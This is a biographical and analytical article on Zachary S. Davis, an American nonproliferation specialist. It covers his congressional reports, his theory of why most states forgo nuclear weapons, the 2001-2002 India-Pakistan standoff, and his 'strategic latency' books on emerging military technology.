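# Zachary S. Davis: nonproliferation specialist and analyst of emerging technology and AI

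## Education, government posts and work on nuclear proliferation, to 2011

Zachary S. Davis (born 1955) is an American political scientist who studies the spread of nuclear weapons and the military consequences of new technology. He worked for Congress, the executive branch and the intelligence community before becoming a senior fellow at the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), the policy research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. His regional focus is South Asia.

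Nonproliferation, Davis's specialty, is policy meant to stop more states or groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, through treaties, inspections, export controls and diplomacy. Counterproliferation covers the intelligence, interdiction and military measures that governments use against weapons programmes that prevention has failed to stop. Deterrence means keeping an adversary from attacking by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. Two countries may deter each other in normal times and still be unstable if each suspects that whichever waits will have its weapons destroyed on the ground. Much of the difficulty of preventing proliferation comes from dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A reactor that generates electricity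 also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb.

### From Congress to the intelligence community

Davis earned a degree in politics at the University of California at Santa Cruz, then a master's and a doctorate in international relations at the University of Virginia, according to his biography at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The biography does not give the years of these degrees.

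He began his career at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the office in the Library of Congress that does policy research for members and committees. He wrote about the nuclear programmes of a dozen countries, including North Korea, Iran, Algeria and Japan. No public record of his start date was found, but he was signing CRS reports by February 1993. He was still on the staff in spring 1999, when the *Nonproliferation Review* published his essay *The Convergence of Arms Control and Nonproliferation*.

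The author note to that essay also dates at least some of his executive branch work to 1997-98, when CRS lent him to two offices. One was the Nonproliferation Bureau of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which handled treaty diplomacy and has since merged into the State Department. The other was the office of the Deputy Secretary of State, which led the American talks with India and Pakistan after both tested nuclear devices in May 1998. The note gives no months, so it is unclear whether Davis was there for any of the talks. The "State Department" entry in his later biographies probably refers to the same loan.

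Those biographies also list service with the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates the departments, and with unnamed congressional committees, which hold hearings and draft the laws on exports and sanctions. The dates of this service are not public.

At Livermore, Davis led the group on proliferation networks in Z Program, the laboratory's intelligence arm, whose staff assess foreign weapons programmes for the US government. Proliferation networks are the brokers, front companies and suppliers through which states buy what export controls would deny them. The date of his Z Program post is not public either. He then served as senior adviser at the National Counterproliferation Center, which coordinates intelligence work on weapons of mass destruction under the Director of National Intelligence.

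The sources differ slightly on the date. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's main biography of Davis and the author note in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2019), his study of military AI, give 2007. Another Livermore biography gives 2006-2007, as does the author note in *Strategic Latency and World Order* (2011), an article on what Davis calls strategic latency, the unused potential of a technology to shift the balance of power. The longer span is the better reading because the 2011 note was written closer to the events and the span includes 2007.

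Much of his government work remains classified. His publication list mentions "numerous" all-source studies of foreign nuclear programmes, meaning studies that draw on every kind of intelligence, and assessments he edited for several agencies at once. It gives no titles or findings. Outsiders can judge his policy arguments but not the quality of his estimates of a particular country's programme.

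### Reports for Congress

Davis's reports for the Congressional Research Service (CRS) drew on public information. *Nonproliferation Regimes* (1993), a 71-page report, compares international controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on missiles. According to the CRS abstract, it gives readers a framework for evaluating the strengths and weaknesses of each system and of the policy options. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs evidently found the study useful, as it published it as a committee document the following month.

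*Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy Issues in the 103rd Congress* (Davis and Donnelly, 1994), a shorter paper written with Warren Donnelly, a senior specialist at CRS, gives a better view of Davis's daily work. It covers in fourteen pages what members of Congress needed to know about the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. The Soviet Union had broken up, leaving its weapons in four new states. Iraq had secretly come close to building a bomb while belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members forswear nuclear weapons and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). North Korea, another member, had apparently diverted plutonium and was keeping inspectors out. The treaty, which had 162 members, was nearing the end of its 25-year term.

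Davis and Donnelly found both progress and problems. South Africa had dismantled six weapons, and Argentina and Brazil had opened their nuclear activities to inspection. The problems included Iraq's success in hiding from the IAEA, the undeclared arsenals of India, Israel and Pakistan, and loose accounting for the world's plutonium. Their list of positive forces oddly includes "settlement of the Kashmir conflict", which in 1994 can only have been a hope.

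Davis and Donnelly's sharpest criticism was that the Clinton administration's policy did not reconcile strict nonproliferation with its wish to sell more high-technology goods abroad. A computer or machine tool sold to a civilian buyer earns money right away, but if it reaches a weapons laboratory, the harm comes much later and affects everybody. They quoted the CIA director at the time on front companies, where a new supplier seemed to appear each time a shipment was stopped. Davis later led a group that worked on this problem.

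The pages of most practical use to a member of Congress list each pending bill, its status and the questions the administration had left open, such as how much plutonium counts as an "excess" stockpile and whether anyone would verify a ban on producing more. Davis and Donnelly advised that American leadership could determine whether the treaty received a long extension or a weak one. In May 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely.

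The same paper noted that officials had not yet clearly distinguished counterproliferation from nonproliferation. The Pentagon had adopted the term "counterproliferation" in December 1993 for a drive to build military capabilities against weapons of mass destruction, and it was unclear how this would affect nonproliferation diplomacy. Davis returned to the problem with Mitchell Reiss, a historian of nuclear decisions, in *U.S. Counterproliferation Doctrine* (1994), which dealt with the doctrine's consequences for budgets, strategy and diplomacy.

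### Why most states have no bomb

In his academic work, Davis examined which of these forces matter most, chiefly in *The Proliferation Puzzle* (1993), which he edited with Benjamin Frankel, and in his own chapter, "The Realist Nuclear Regime". (Livermore's list of his publications dates the book to 1995, but the publisher's copyright is 1993 and a trade record lists the paperback as published that September.) The editors wanted hypotheses that scholars could test, and they grouped the chapters by school. Four realist essays come first, followed by five on factors within the state and then a group of formal and economic models, including a forecast of whether Taiwan would build a bomb.

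Realism is the theory that states have no authority above them and so must secure their own survival, which they do by seeking power. It seems to predict far more nuclear-armed states than exist. If the bomb is the strongest weapon and a state can't rely on anyone else for protection, every state able to build one should. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Three decades later, Davis and Donnelly counted five declared arsenals and three undeclared ones. Most countries had also signed a treaty promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, which fits the theory even less well.

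According to Ogilvie-White's reconstruction in *Is There a Theory of Nuclear Proliferation?* (1996), Davis argued that realists had defined power too narrowly, and that it includes political influence and economic strength as well as military force. On this view, a government builds a bomb only if it would add to the country's security once all three are counted, and often it would not. The weapon may frighten a neighbour into building its own, or the owner may lose trade and allies. A state in that position has a selfish reason to forgo the bomb and to join an arrangement that keeps its rivals without one too, so cooperation does not depend on goodwill.

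Argentina and Brazil, for example, could each have pursued a nuclear weapon, but each would then have faced a nuclear-armed rival next door. With inspectors in both countries, each gives up an option of doubtful value and gets reliable evidence that the other has done the same. The great powers have their own motive for supporting the system. Davis argued in his 1999 essay that nonproliferation preserves a status quo that suits the states that already have nuclear weapons.

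Davis's theory improved on the realism of the time. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known realist, thought that the spread of nuclear weapons would make states more cautious and the world more stable. John Mearsheimer predicted in 1993 that Ukraine would keep the warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union because it feared Russia. Ukraine gave them up in exchange for American aid and security assurances. A theory based only on military power gets this case wrong, but Davis's version can explain it. Ogilvie-White wrote in 1996 that Ukraine had disarmed without threats to its security. That no longer holds after Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its invasion in 2022. These events don't refute Davis's theory, which concerns what leaders expect when they choose, but the next government offered such a bargain will expect something different.

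Davis wrote that classical realism gives "a complete explanation for the causes of nuclear proliferation" and of the international response to it. Ogilvie-White called this an exaggeration, with good reason. Some states have built weapons that arguably made them less safe, and others have stayed outside the treaty despite strong incentives to join. She thought many of the answers lay in domestic politics. Her best example is South Africa, which had no nuclear-armed neighbours and could not reach the Soviet Union with its own weapons. Its isolation came from apartheid, a domestic policy that owed little to the international system.

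Davis answered this argument by saying that domestic factors exist but are "secondary" to international incentives. He would have needed cases to establish that ranking, and Peter Lavoy, one of his own contributors, made this harder. Lavoy argued in the same collection that officials who want the bomb talk up their country's insecurity until others believe in it. If he is right, the bomb's supporters partly create the sense of threat that Davis treats as a cause. The wider definition of power is also a problem, because once prestige, trade and political standing all count towards security, almost any decision can be explained afterwards as serving it, and the theory gives little help in predicting the next one.

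By 2011 Davis was less categorical, and gave domestic politics a role alongside outside pressure. In *Strategic Latency and World Order* he noted that only nine countries had ever turned the ability to build nuclear weapons into an arsenal, while scores of others ran reactors that gave them a head start. He credited this restraint to "internal constraints combined with manipulation of external forces" by powerful countries such as the United States. The wider debate remains unsettled. Scott Sagan wrote in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a later review of the field, that researchers still lacked robust knowledge even of how civilian nuclear power relates to the acquisition of weapons.

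### Preventing the bomb or managing it

Throughout the 1999 essay, the fullest statement of his own policy views from these years, Davis reasons that if states stay in the treaty because it benefits them, the United States should be careful never to make leaving more beneficial.

Davis began by distinguishing Cold War arms control, which managed a rivalry between two countries that already had thousands of warheads, from nonproliferation, which was supposed to keep new countries from having any. He thought Washington was losing this distinction. During the 1990s officials began to mix the two sets of methods. Davis approved of this in Russia, where American money helped destroy weapons that had been aimed at the United States and guard material that might otherwise have been stolen. He saw no case for doing the same in China, which was building up its forces and had not lost control of its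 nuclear complex.

Other mixtures worried him more. The 1994 agreement with North Korea supplied oil, food and reactors to a government in breach of its obligations. Davis conceded that it may have been the best deal available, but Russian and Iranian officials were already citing it to defend reactor sales to Iran. He saw a similar flaw in a proposed treaty to end the production of bomb material, which would probably leave existing stockpiles alone and might treat India, Pakistan and Israel much like the five recognised nuclear powers. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa, which had given up weapons or the means to make them, could fairly ask what they had gained. He also thought the treaty's inspections would strain the IAEA, which was already short of money.

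He was also wary of force. He considered counterproliferation essential, but thought that pursuing it recklessly could drive states to acquire the weapons it was meant to remove, as protection against American attack. He also thought military action to enforce a rule works best when other countries still regard the rule as legitimate.

South Asia was the hardest case. After the 1998 tests, some analysts urged the United States to accept India and Pakistan as nuclear powers and help them handle their weapons safely, for instance with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. Davis objected that the United States would be helping proliferation along, that it might skirt the NPT's ban on assisting new weapon states, and that other countries would expect the same treatment. These are serious points about precedent, but they do not fully answer the safety argument,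 because a warhead without a lock is dangerous whether or not the United States approves of the country that has it.

Davis had called the nuclear test ban treaty the top priority for keeping faith with the states that had renounced nuclear weapons, but the U.S. Senate rejected it in October 1999. He had also warned against selling nuclear technology to countries that refused full inspection. The main supplier states still made an exception for India in 2008, at American urging.

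### The India-Pakistan crisis of 2001-2002

In 1999 Davis acknowledged that India and Pakistan might one day find some use for classical arms control. Three years later the two countries came close to war, which made the question urgent, and he subsequently edited a book about the crisis, *The India-Pakistan Military Standoff*. Library catalogues list a first edition from Palgrave Macmillan in 2011, a trade listing dates the electronic edition to January of that year, and Davis's author note in the winter 2011 issue of *Orbis* describes the book as due "this year". Several biographies date it to 2014, which is a mistake or perhaps refers to a reprint.

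In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian Parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and mobilised its army along the border. Pakistan mobilised too, and the two forces faced each other for most of the following year. According to the publisher's summary of Davis's volume, the danger was that a full-scale conventional war might bring the Pakistani army close to defeat, and that Pakistan would then turn to nuclear weapons.

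India and Pakistan faced a different problem from the superpowers. India had the larger army and could hope to win a conventional war, but the closer it came to winning, the more reason Pakistan would have to use the bomb. For its mobilisation to achieve anything, India had to make the threat of invasion believable without pushing Pakistan to that point, and it could not know exactly where that point was. Pakistan benefited from letting the limit seem low. Deterrence of this kind may hold for months and then fail because one side misreads the other.

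Davis's book covers five areas: the political history behind the crisis, the conventional military balance, nuclear issues, the diplomacy that defused the crisis, and arms control and confidence-building. Neil Joeck, a colleague of Davis's at CGSR, thought the book would help optimists avoid another crisis and pessimists manage one. Mitchell Reiss, who had written with Davis for Congress in 1994 and had since been director of policy planning at the State Department, warned in his endorsement of the book that whatever defused the 2001-2002 crisis might be missing or might not work the next time.

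Both men were close to the editor, so their praise is of little use as a review, but Reiss's warning has held up. In 2002 the Indian army stayed on its own side of the border. In 2019, after an attack on its security forces in Kashmir, India sent aircraft to bomb a target inside Pakistan, and in May 2025, after another attack in Kashmir, it fired missiles.

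## Strategic latency: from nuclear weapons to emerging technology, 2009-2018

Nuclear latency is the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, in a country that has not built them. It comes with the plants and trained staff of a civilian nuclear programme, which the NPT promises to help its members build. Inspectors can check how a government uses its plants today, but not whether a later government will want weapons.

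Davis used Japan as his example in his 2011 *Orbis* article. He noted that it had plutonium, a civilian rocket programme and an excellent nonproliferation record, and described it as "a few screwdriver turns" away from a weapon. Japanese officials denied that the plutonium and rockets had anything to do with national security, but Davis did not believe them. He thought Japan's choice might depend on whether it kept trusting the United States to protect it from its neighbours. He called this kind of policy hedging, in which a government stays able to build a weapon quickly without alarming everyone by building one.

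The same reasoning applies beyond uranium. A vaccine plant can also grow pathogens, and a factory that makes pesticides has much of what it needs to make nerve agents. Strategic latency is the general version of the idea. *Strategic Latency and World Power*, a 2014 e-book that Davis co-edited, traces the project to a meeting that CGSR hosted in November 2009. Much of the credit for the concept goes to Ron Lehman, a former director of CGSR who had earlier run the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Davis and Nacht (2018) call Lehman its "intellectual godfather" in *Strategic Latency*, a later collection of essays from the same project. Michael Nacht is a professor of public policy at Berkeley and a former assistant secretary of defense. CGSR organised the workshops and funded research for the 2018 volume, and the intelligence official Larry Gershwin backed the work from the start.

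### Why usable technology goes unused

In the *Orbis* article, Davis set out to explain why so much technology with military potential lies dormant and to identify the signs that someone is about to turn it into a weapon.

Davis began with the history of science, where useful ideas have often gone unused. Archimedes anticipated parts of the calculus some 2,000 years before Newton and Leibniz, and Leonardo da Vinci sketched a parachute, a tank and a submarine that nobody built for centuries. Davis concluded that progress is uneven and hard to predict, and that slow periods can be beneficial because they give people time to adapt.

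Davis's comparison of Leonardo's tank with Sweden's nuclear weapons program is looser than he makes it sound. The tank stayed on paper largely because nobody had an engine to drive it, whereas Sweden had the engineers and the reactors and came close to a nuclear weapon before deciding against it. Only the Swedish case involves restraint, which policymakers would like to understand and prolong.

Davis's evidence for restraint is much stronger for weapons of mass destruction. He added Taiwan, which also stopped short of a bomb, to familiar nuclear examples such as Brazil and Ukraine. The chemical and biological cases support his argument better because the technology is far easier to get. Any country with a modern chemical or pharmaceutical industry has a good part of what it needs, yet only a handful are known to have turned germs into weapons. Armies have used chemical weapons in war, but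 long periods without their use followed. Davis concluded that lack of access to technology had not been the main thing holding states back. He listed other possible reasons (cost, doubtful military value, international norms, domestic politics, counterproliferation) but did not rank them.

That omission matters because the explanations lead to different predictions. Armies that avoided nerve gas because it is unreliable on a battlefield could quickly start using it if they had a better delivery system, while armies that thought it shameful might still refuse. Davis admitted that nobody understood these forces well enough to draw conclusions about newer technologies. Two years after his article, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people.

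He also acknowledged that militaries had adopted rockets, radar and computers almost at once. His most curious example of a technology they did not adopt so readily is incapacitating agents, drugs that would leave an army or a population confused and defenceless. The Soviet Union and the United States both tried to make weapons of mind-altering drugs and both gave up. Davis wrote that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not ban such substances, but it does ban their use in war, because its definition of a toxic chemical includes those that incapacitate temporarily. The treaty does allow exceptions for law enforcement. Russian special forces used a fentanyl-type drug in 2002 to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre.

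### Terrorists, smugglers and small workshops

Governments mostly had the capability but lacked the intent, and Davis thought the reverse was true of terrorists. They were quick to adapt whatever technology they could get. The gunmen who attacked Mumbai in November 2008 used satellite imagery, GPS and live television coverage, and insurgents had intercepted video from American drones. But no terrorist group was known to have its own weapons of mass destruction. Al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried to make chemical weapons in small production units. Most groups would have to steal or borrow from the industries of states.

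The usual defence is export controls, which require a licence for the sale of sensitive goods and refuse it to suspect buyers. Davis thought they had worked better than their critics allowed. They keep some goods from some buyers and also produce information, since a company that lies about where a machine tool is going reveals something about its customer. Still, he thought governments were losing control of technology. Nuclear technology came out of a secret government project, so the state could decide who saw it. By 2011 most new technology came from private companies, officials were trying to catch up with what was already on the market, and once a technology was sold, its use depended on the buyer's intentions.

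A.Q. Khan showed how far a determined supplier could evade these controls. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had led his country's uranium enrichment work, sold nuclear technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran through a network of foreign workshops and middlemen. Davis called this the "Walmart model of proliferation", with production offshore and a global supply chain. He then worried about a "mom and pop" version, in which someone might eventually make a chemical or biological weapon with no industry behind them. Computer-controlled machine tools were becoming cheap enough for hobbyists, and drug companies were learning to make specialised chemicals in very small batches. Small batches are safer for the companies but also easier to hide.

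He was partly joking, but the article does rely on this prospect, and the Khan case doesn't support it very well. Davis described Khan's goods as do-it-yourself nuclear weapons kits. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a warhead design, but still had no working enrichment plant when it surrendered them after renouncing its programme in December 2003. The skill to use the equipment was much harder to buy. North Korea and Iran did far more with what they bought because they had their own engineers and were willing to spend decades on the work.

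### Three remedies and their limits

Davis's first proposal was that countries with a new capability should refrain from making weapons with it, and should let others see that they are refraining. His model was the programme under which the United States helped former Soviet states retire their weapons, which grew into joint research among scientists on both sides. A government that can see what a rival's laboratories are doing has less reason to build something in response. Davis reasoned that an unused capability is usually less threatening than a finished weapon, but it can still provoke an attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, although Iran had not built a bomb. Davis conceded that restraint was already eroding in cyberspace and in orbit, where China had shot down one of its own satellites in 2007 and the United States had done the same a year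 later.

He then turned to norms, shared expectations that decent governments do not use certain weapons. A norm cannot stop anyone from making or owning a weapon, and it is difficult to enforce. Davis saw value in norms because a leader who wants to use such a weapon must deliberately defy the rest of the world. Leaders could start building norms without waiting for a treaty.

Global governance, the most ambitious proposal, would extend the NPT's bargain to other fields, giving states access to technology in return for a promise not to make weapons of it. Davis was pessimistic about its chances. Iran, India, Brazil and China saw the existing rules as the work of countries that had already taken the advantages for themselves, and they were less willing than ever to accept limits. Any new bargain would have to offer rewards that were "tangible, immediate and lasting", and there was no world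 government to punish cheating. A 1978 convention against altering the weather or the environment as a means of warfare had nobody to monitor it. He thought that states would ultimately decide according to their own security, and that fear of attack would turn latent technology into weapons faster than anything else.

All three remedies work mainly on governments, but the danger he described most vividly came from individuals and small groups, who don't sign treaties or care about a country's reputation. For them he proposed only tough domestic laws, which he covered in a single sentence.

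### From a dormant condition to a potential to exploit

The 2011 article defines strategic latency as "a condition in which technologies that could provide military (or economic) advantage remain untapped". Davis closed by urging governments to leave such technologies unused and keep latency "as latent as possible for as long as possible".

By 2014 the emphasis had shifted, and the e-book defined strategic latency as the inherent potential of technologies to bring about significant shifts in the military or economic balance of power. A technology can have that potential whether or not anyone has taken it up. In the 2018 volume, Davis and Nacht broadened the term further. They wrote that most technologies can serve both good and harmful ends, and called this "Janus-faced potential" strategic latency. In his 2019 study of military AI, Davis again tied the term to the balance of power and applied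 it to old technologies as well as new ones.

The term "strategic latency" thus first referred to restraint and later to opportunity and threat, although the wording from the 2009 meeting already mentioned "game-changing threats" that stay latent until an adversary uses them. The change caused confusion in practice. Diplomatic Courier's *Emerging Technologies Strategic Latency and China's Rapid Rush Towards Innovation*, a magazine report on the e-book's launch, quoted the 2009 wording and then explained latency as the delay between a technology's arrival and its use in defence programmes. It concluded that the United States should make that delay as short as possible, the reverse of Davis's advice in 2011. The confusion is understandable, because an American official would want a rival's technology to stay latent and the Pentagon's own to be ready soon.

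The 139-page e-book was the laboratory's first. Davis, Lehman and Nacht edited it, and Los Alamos, the other main weapons design laboratory, was a partner. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Laboratory publishes national security book*, it concentrates on three technologies: lasers, robotics and additive manufacturing (3D printing). The editors prepared it after discussions with members of the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the American intelligence agencies. The council's chairman, Christopher Kojm, gave the keynote at the launch in June 2014 at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Lehman advised the audience to build forces diverse enough to survive a surprise instead of trying to guess every one.

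The 2018 volume is divided into three colour-coded parts. Red covers foreign threats, including which countries or groups are developing the means to do serious harm and how intelligence agencies would know. White covers the political, historical and economic context. Blue covers what the United States itself does with technology, mostly how the Pentagon buys it. In Blue, Toby Redshaw, writing from a business background, thought the government was badly suited to Silicon Valley's speed and tolerance of failure, while Brian Holmes defended the Pentagon's experiments in buying from start-ups as slow but worthwhile reform.

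A chapter on Chinese neuroscience shows how the Red part works and where it can go wrong. Celeste Chen, Jacob Andriola and James Giordano counted 1,612 Chinese publications in the field in 2007 and 6,664 in 2015. They argued that weak patent rules and state control of universities would let the government take over any of this research for military use. The increase is evidence of growing capability but not of military intent, because research aimed only at better dementia treatments would produce much the same increase.

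Davis and Nacht themselves wrote the chapter on terrorists, in which they asked whether new technology would give terrorist groups enough firepower to have strategic effects, meaning effects on the scale of the balance of power. They were certain that terrorists' capabilities would steadily improve, but thought strategic effects unlikely, with nuclear weapons the only potential exception. This assessment is much less alarming than the "personal WMD" of 2011.

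### Objections from inside the project

The 2018 volume itself contains some of the best criticism of the concept. C. Wes Spain asked why expected attacks so rarely come, and compared two kinds of weapon that officials had warned about for decades, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles and biological weapons. According to State Department figures from 2011, such missiles had hit 40 civilian aircraft since 1975, causing about 28 crashes and more than 800 deaths. Spain found only two successful biological attacks by anyone other than a state since the Second World War. A cult in Oregon poisoned restaurant food with salmonella in 1984, making 751 people ill but killing none, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five.

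Forecasters of missile and biological attacks knew a lot about the technology but little about the people who might use it. Seven in ten of the aircraft hit by missiles went down, so the experts were right that the weapon works, but they overestimated how often groups would choose it. A group has to want mass casualties, prefer aircraft to other targets, train a crew and get it close to an airport with a working missile, and a bomb is usually simpler. The figures on biological attacks suggest that skill matters there too. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, but all ten of its biological attacks failed.

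Spain blamed incentives. An analyst who warns of an attack that never comes can say that the warning worked or that the danger still lies ahead, but one who misses an attack has failed. Promotion depends partly on reaching senior officials, who don't read reports that little has changed. As a result, duller problems get neglected. While officials talked about a "cyber Pearl Harbor", hackers took the personnel records of 21.5 million people from a government office whose network had well-known weaknesses.

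This is a serious problem for strategic latency, a concept that leads analysts to imagine what a technology might do. The editors, Davis and Nacht, accepted much of this criticism. They summarised Spain's chapter as a case of dramatic scenarios overwhelming sober analysis, and Davis had written in 2011 that worst cases seldom happen. But the technology is changing fast, and two small attacks in seventy years are weak evidence of what a skilled group could do with tools that did not exist for most of that time. Spain also noted that biology may give much less warning time than other fields.

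Joseph Pilat, a nuclear policy specialist at Los Alamos, raised the opposite objection. According to the editors' summary, he argued that few if any current technologies can match the effect of nuclear weapons on world politics, and that by this standard cyberattacks would not count as strategic weapons. If he is right, the only clear case of strategic latency is nuclear latency, which already had its own term. The 2014 definition avoids this problem by requiring only a "significant" shift in the balance of power, but it does not say how large that is. Daniel Tapia-Jimenez, another contributor, proposed that a technology qualifies if it has at least two of five features, such as changing what people can do or changing how they think about a problem. Submarine-launched missiles pass this test, as they should, but the telephone probably would too, so the test may be too broad.

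Pilat also showed that latency is a poor guide even in the nuclear case. Because technology has spread, a country no longer needs an advanced industry to try for a bomb, and many countries with an advanced industry have not tried. He estimated that a state with little nuclear experience might need more than a decade to get a weapon and a moderately capable one about five years, while the most advanced might build a few crude devices in less than a year. Stolen material or foreign help could shorten any of these timelines. Even an advanced state would need considerably longer to build an arsenal that was tested and fitted to missiles.

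Pilat's account of Japan is very different from Davis's screwdriver phrase. Pilat thought it unlikely that Japan would build an arsenal without also building dedicated delivery systems and a command network to control them, and it might well want defences against attack in place first. A handful of hurried bombs could leave it in greater danger from Russia, China or North Korea than having none. Pilat's account seems more realistic, because Davis's phrase describes only how close Japan is to a nuclear device, and a deterrent would require much more.

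Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore asked how much governments should spend on new defence technology. They started from the nineteenth century, when navies went from sail to steam and from wood to steel, and states began to plan for invention instead of waiting for it. Innovating first can erode a state's lead. Britain's launch of the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 made all older battleships obsolete, and because Britain had the most of them, its rivals could then compete on more equal terms. Blanken and Lepore used game theory to model the tension between competitive markets and states in search of security, and reached what Davis and Nacht called "sobering conclusions" about such spending. The economist David Chu drew on history to make a related argument, that buyers of major weapons should give more weight to proven technology and to what the adversary is trying to achieve.

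The editors replied to Blanken, Lepore and Chu that technology has to serve a strategy. They wrote that even the most advanced weapon can fail if its buyers have thought only about the enemy's technology and ignored the enemy's aims and culture. *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better*, a 2018 article in The Strategy Bridge, treated this as the volume's main conclusion. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the concept of latency.

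The editors claimed little explanatory power for the concept. They had no comprehensive theory, doubted that anyone could build a model to forecast how people will use technology for their security, and said that even the direction of cause and effect was unclear. They called the book a "heuristic device", a way of organising research. The book therefore has no general answer to the second question of 2011, about the signs that a latent capability is about to become a weapon. The closest is Pilat's list for nuclear programmes, which includes tests of high explosives, work on delivery systems, and nuclear plants that make no sense for the country's energy needs. Pilat could write it because governments had been watching nuclear programmes for seventy years.

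## Teaching at the Naval Postgraduate School and technology for special operations forces

While Davis was working on latency at Livermore, he also taught at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), a graduate university that the US Navy runs in Monterey, California. Most of its students are mid-career military officers from all the American services and from allied countries. NPS's recruiting brochure *Defense Analysis* (2024) lists 360 teaching faculty and advertises a wargaming centre and sites for field experiments. The Defense Analysis department awards an 18-month master's degree. According to NPS's *Highlights of Operationally Significant NPS Research* (2022), every student in the department completes a thesis or a capstone project, and much of the department's research concerns special operations forces. These are small units, such as the Navy SEALs, that train for missions conventional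 forces do not carry out.

Davis's 2011 *Orbis* article lists him as a visiting research professor at the school, and by 2018 he was a research professor. According to his Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory biography, he taught courses on counterproliferation, but it doesn't give the course titles or his department. Much less is known about what he taught than about his writing, because no public syllabus has been found, nor any thesis that names him as supervisor.

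The subject suited the students. In 2017 Special Operations Command, the headquarters for all American special operations forces, took over coordinating the Pentagon's plans for countering weapons of mass destruction. An officer who studied counterproliferation in Monterey might later have to plan how to seize a nuclear site.

### Ranking military needs

Davis's colleague Leo Blanken, an associate professor of defense analysis at the school, had contributed to the 2018 volume on strategic latency. That year the two described its lessons for military planners in their article for The Strategy Bridge.

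Blanken and Davis began by citing Elon Musk, who had called artificial intelligence far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and the Director of National Intelligence, who in 2016 had listed gene editing among the weapons of mass destruction. They accepted such alarming scenarios as thought experiments but did not want policy based on them. They argued that what a technology can do matters less than who would use it and what those users want. They also wanted a wider range of people, including technologists and soldiers with field experience, to judge the threat, and cited Jennifer Snow's advice to consult the hobbyists and hackers who already work with 3D printers.

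They attributed Washington's confusion to a change in who led the development of technology. For most of American history, they wrote, the armed forces had led and private firms had built on the results, as with interchangeable parts, aviation and GPS satellite navigation. Now business led, and officials did not understand it well. Their account of military leadership is true of the Cold War but less so of earlier periods. Aviation fits it poorly, because the War Department paid Samuel Langley $50,000 for an aeroplane that fell into the Potomac in December 1903, nine days before the Wright brothers flew one they had paid for themselves.

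The Pentagon's new National Defense Strategy listed the capabilities that would matter against a major power, but Blanken and Davis thought it had too little on what to give up to pay for them. They pointed out in the article that counterterrorism may require very different equipment from a great-power war, a war in space or a campaign against weapons of mass destruction.

The Reaper drone, which they did not discuss, is a good test of that example. It can circle over a militant camp for most of a day and then fire a missile, which made it valuable in Afghanistan, where the Taliban could rarely hit it. But it is slow and easy to see on radar. The Houthis in Yemen shot down seven in about six weeks in spring 2025, and China has far better air defences. Testing the drone therefore cannot settle whether the government should spend its next billion dollars on Reapers, because that depends on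 which war the government ranks first.

Blanken and Davis wanted the government, once it had its ranking, to choose a mix of old and new technologies that would exploit an adversary's vulnerabilities and reduce American ones. Old technology is an important part of the mix. An invasion fleet has to cross water, for instance, so a defender may get more from sea mines, which are cheap and more than a century old, than from a new invention. Blanken and Davis also warned that buying technology for its own sake can help an enemy, who lets the United States pay for the research and then copies what works.

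The article's weakness is that it doesn't rank priorities. It tells leaders that "hard choices are mandatory" but makes none, not even between terrorism and China. Few officials would disagree with the principle, but choosing is difficult because each service, and each member of Congress with a factory to protect, has different priorities.

### From restraint to use

On 7 May 2019 Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Pentagon programme that puts commanders' problems to outside researchers, held a panel on Davis and Nacht's 2018 volume as part of a speaker series for Special Operations Command. Davis introduced the concept and the book's three-colour scheme. James Giordano covered Chinese neuroscience, and Wes Spain discussed the threats that had not materialised. James Canton, a futurist, talked about how governments and others might exploit big data and AI, and what that would mean for intelligence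 agencies. Snow, an Air Force lieutenant colonel working at the command, described malicious uses of 3D printing, and Frank Gac compared the kinds of government-business partnership that had worked in the past.

Snow and Gac were by then also helping Davis with a much larger book. *Strategic Latency Unleashed* (2021) has 581 pages, and the Center for Global Security Research lists five editors: Davis, Gac, Christopher Rager, Philip Reiner and Snow. Davis's documented role is first-named editor. John Friberg counted close to 40 chapters by almost 60 writers in his notice for the website SOF News, *Book – "Strategic Latency Unleashed"*, and dated the start of the project to 2018. The book's six parts cover geopolitics, biology, materials, private business, digital technology and military operations.

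The book's premise is that technology is changing warfare and that special operations forces must change with it. The Center for Global Security Research, in its description of the book, is optimistic because these units are used to adapting. Experienced operators co-wrote the chapters or reviewed them for accuracy and relevance, which should have caught many civilian misunderstandings. But because the reviewers belonged to the community under discussion, they may have been less likely than outsiders to ask whether some other force would do a job better.

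Davis's purpose had widened considerably since 2011, when he urged governments to leave dangerous technologies unused for as long as possible. A third of the 2018 volume was about how the Pentagon buys technology, and the 2021 volume also covered how American special operations soldiers should use it. Friberg, who served in the Army's Special Forces, quoted the book's statement that technology makes these soldiers' jobs "harder in some ways and easier in others".

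The two aims are partly compatible. Davis's case for restraint was always strongest for weapons of mass destruction, and nobody expects an army to give up ordinary improvements such as better radios. But he had also proposed that countries with a new capability let others see their restraint, and a 581-page public book on how American commandos might exploit new technology gives rivals the opposite impression.

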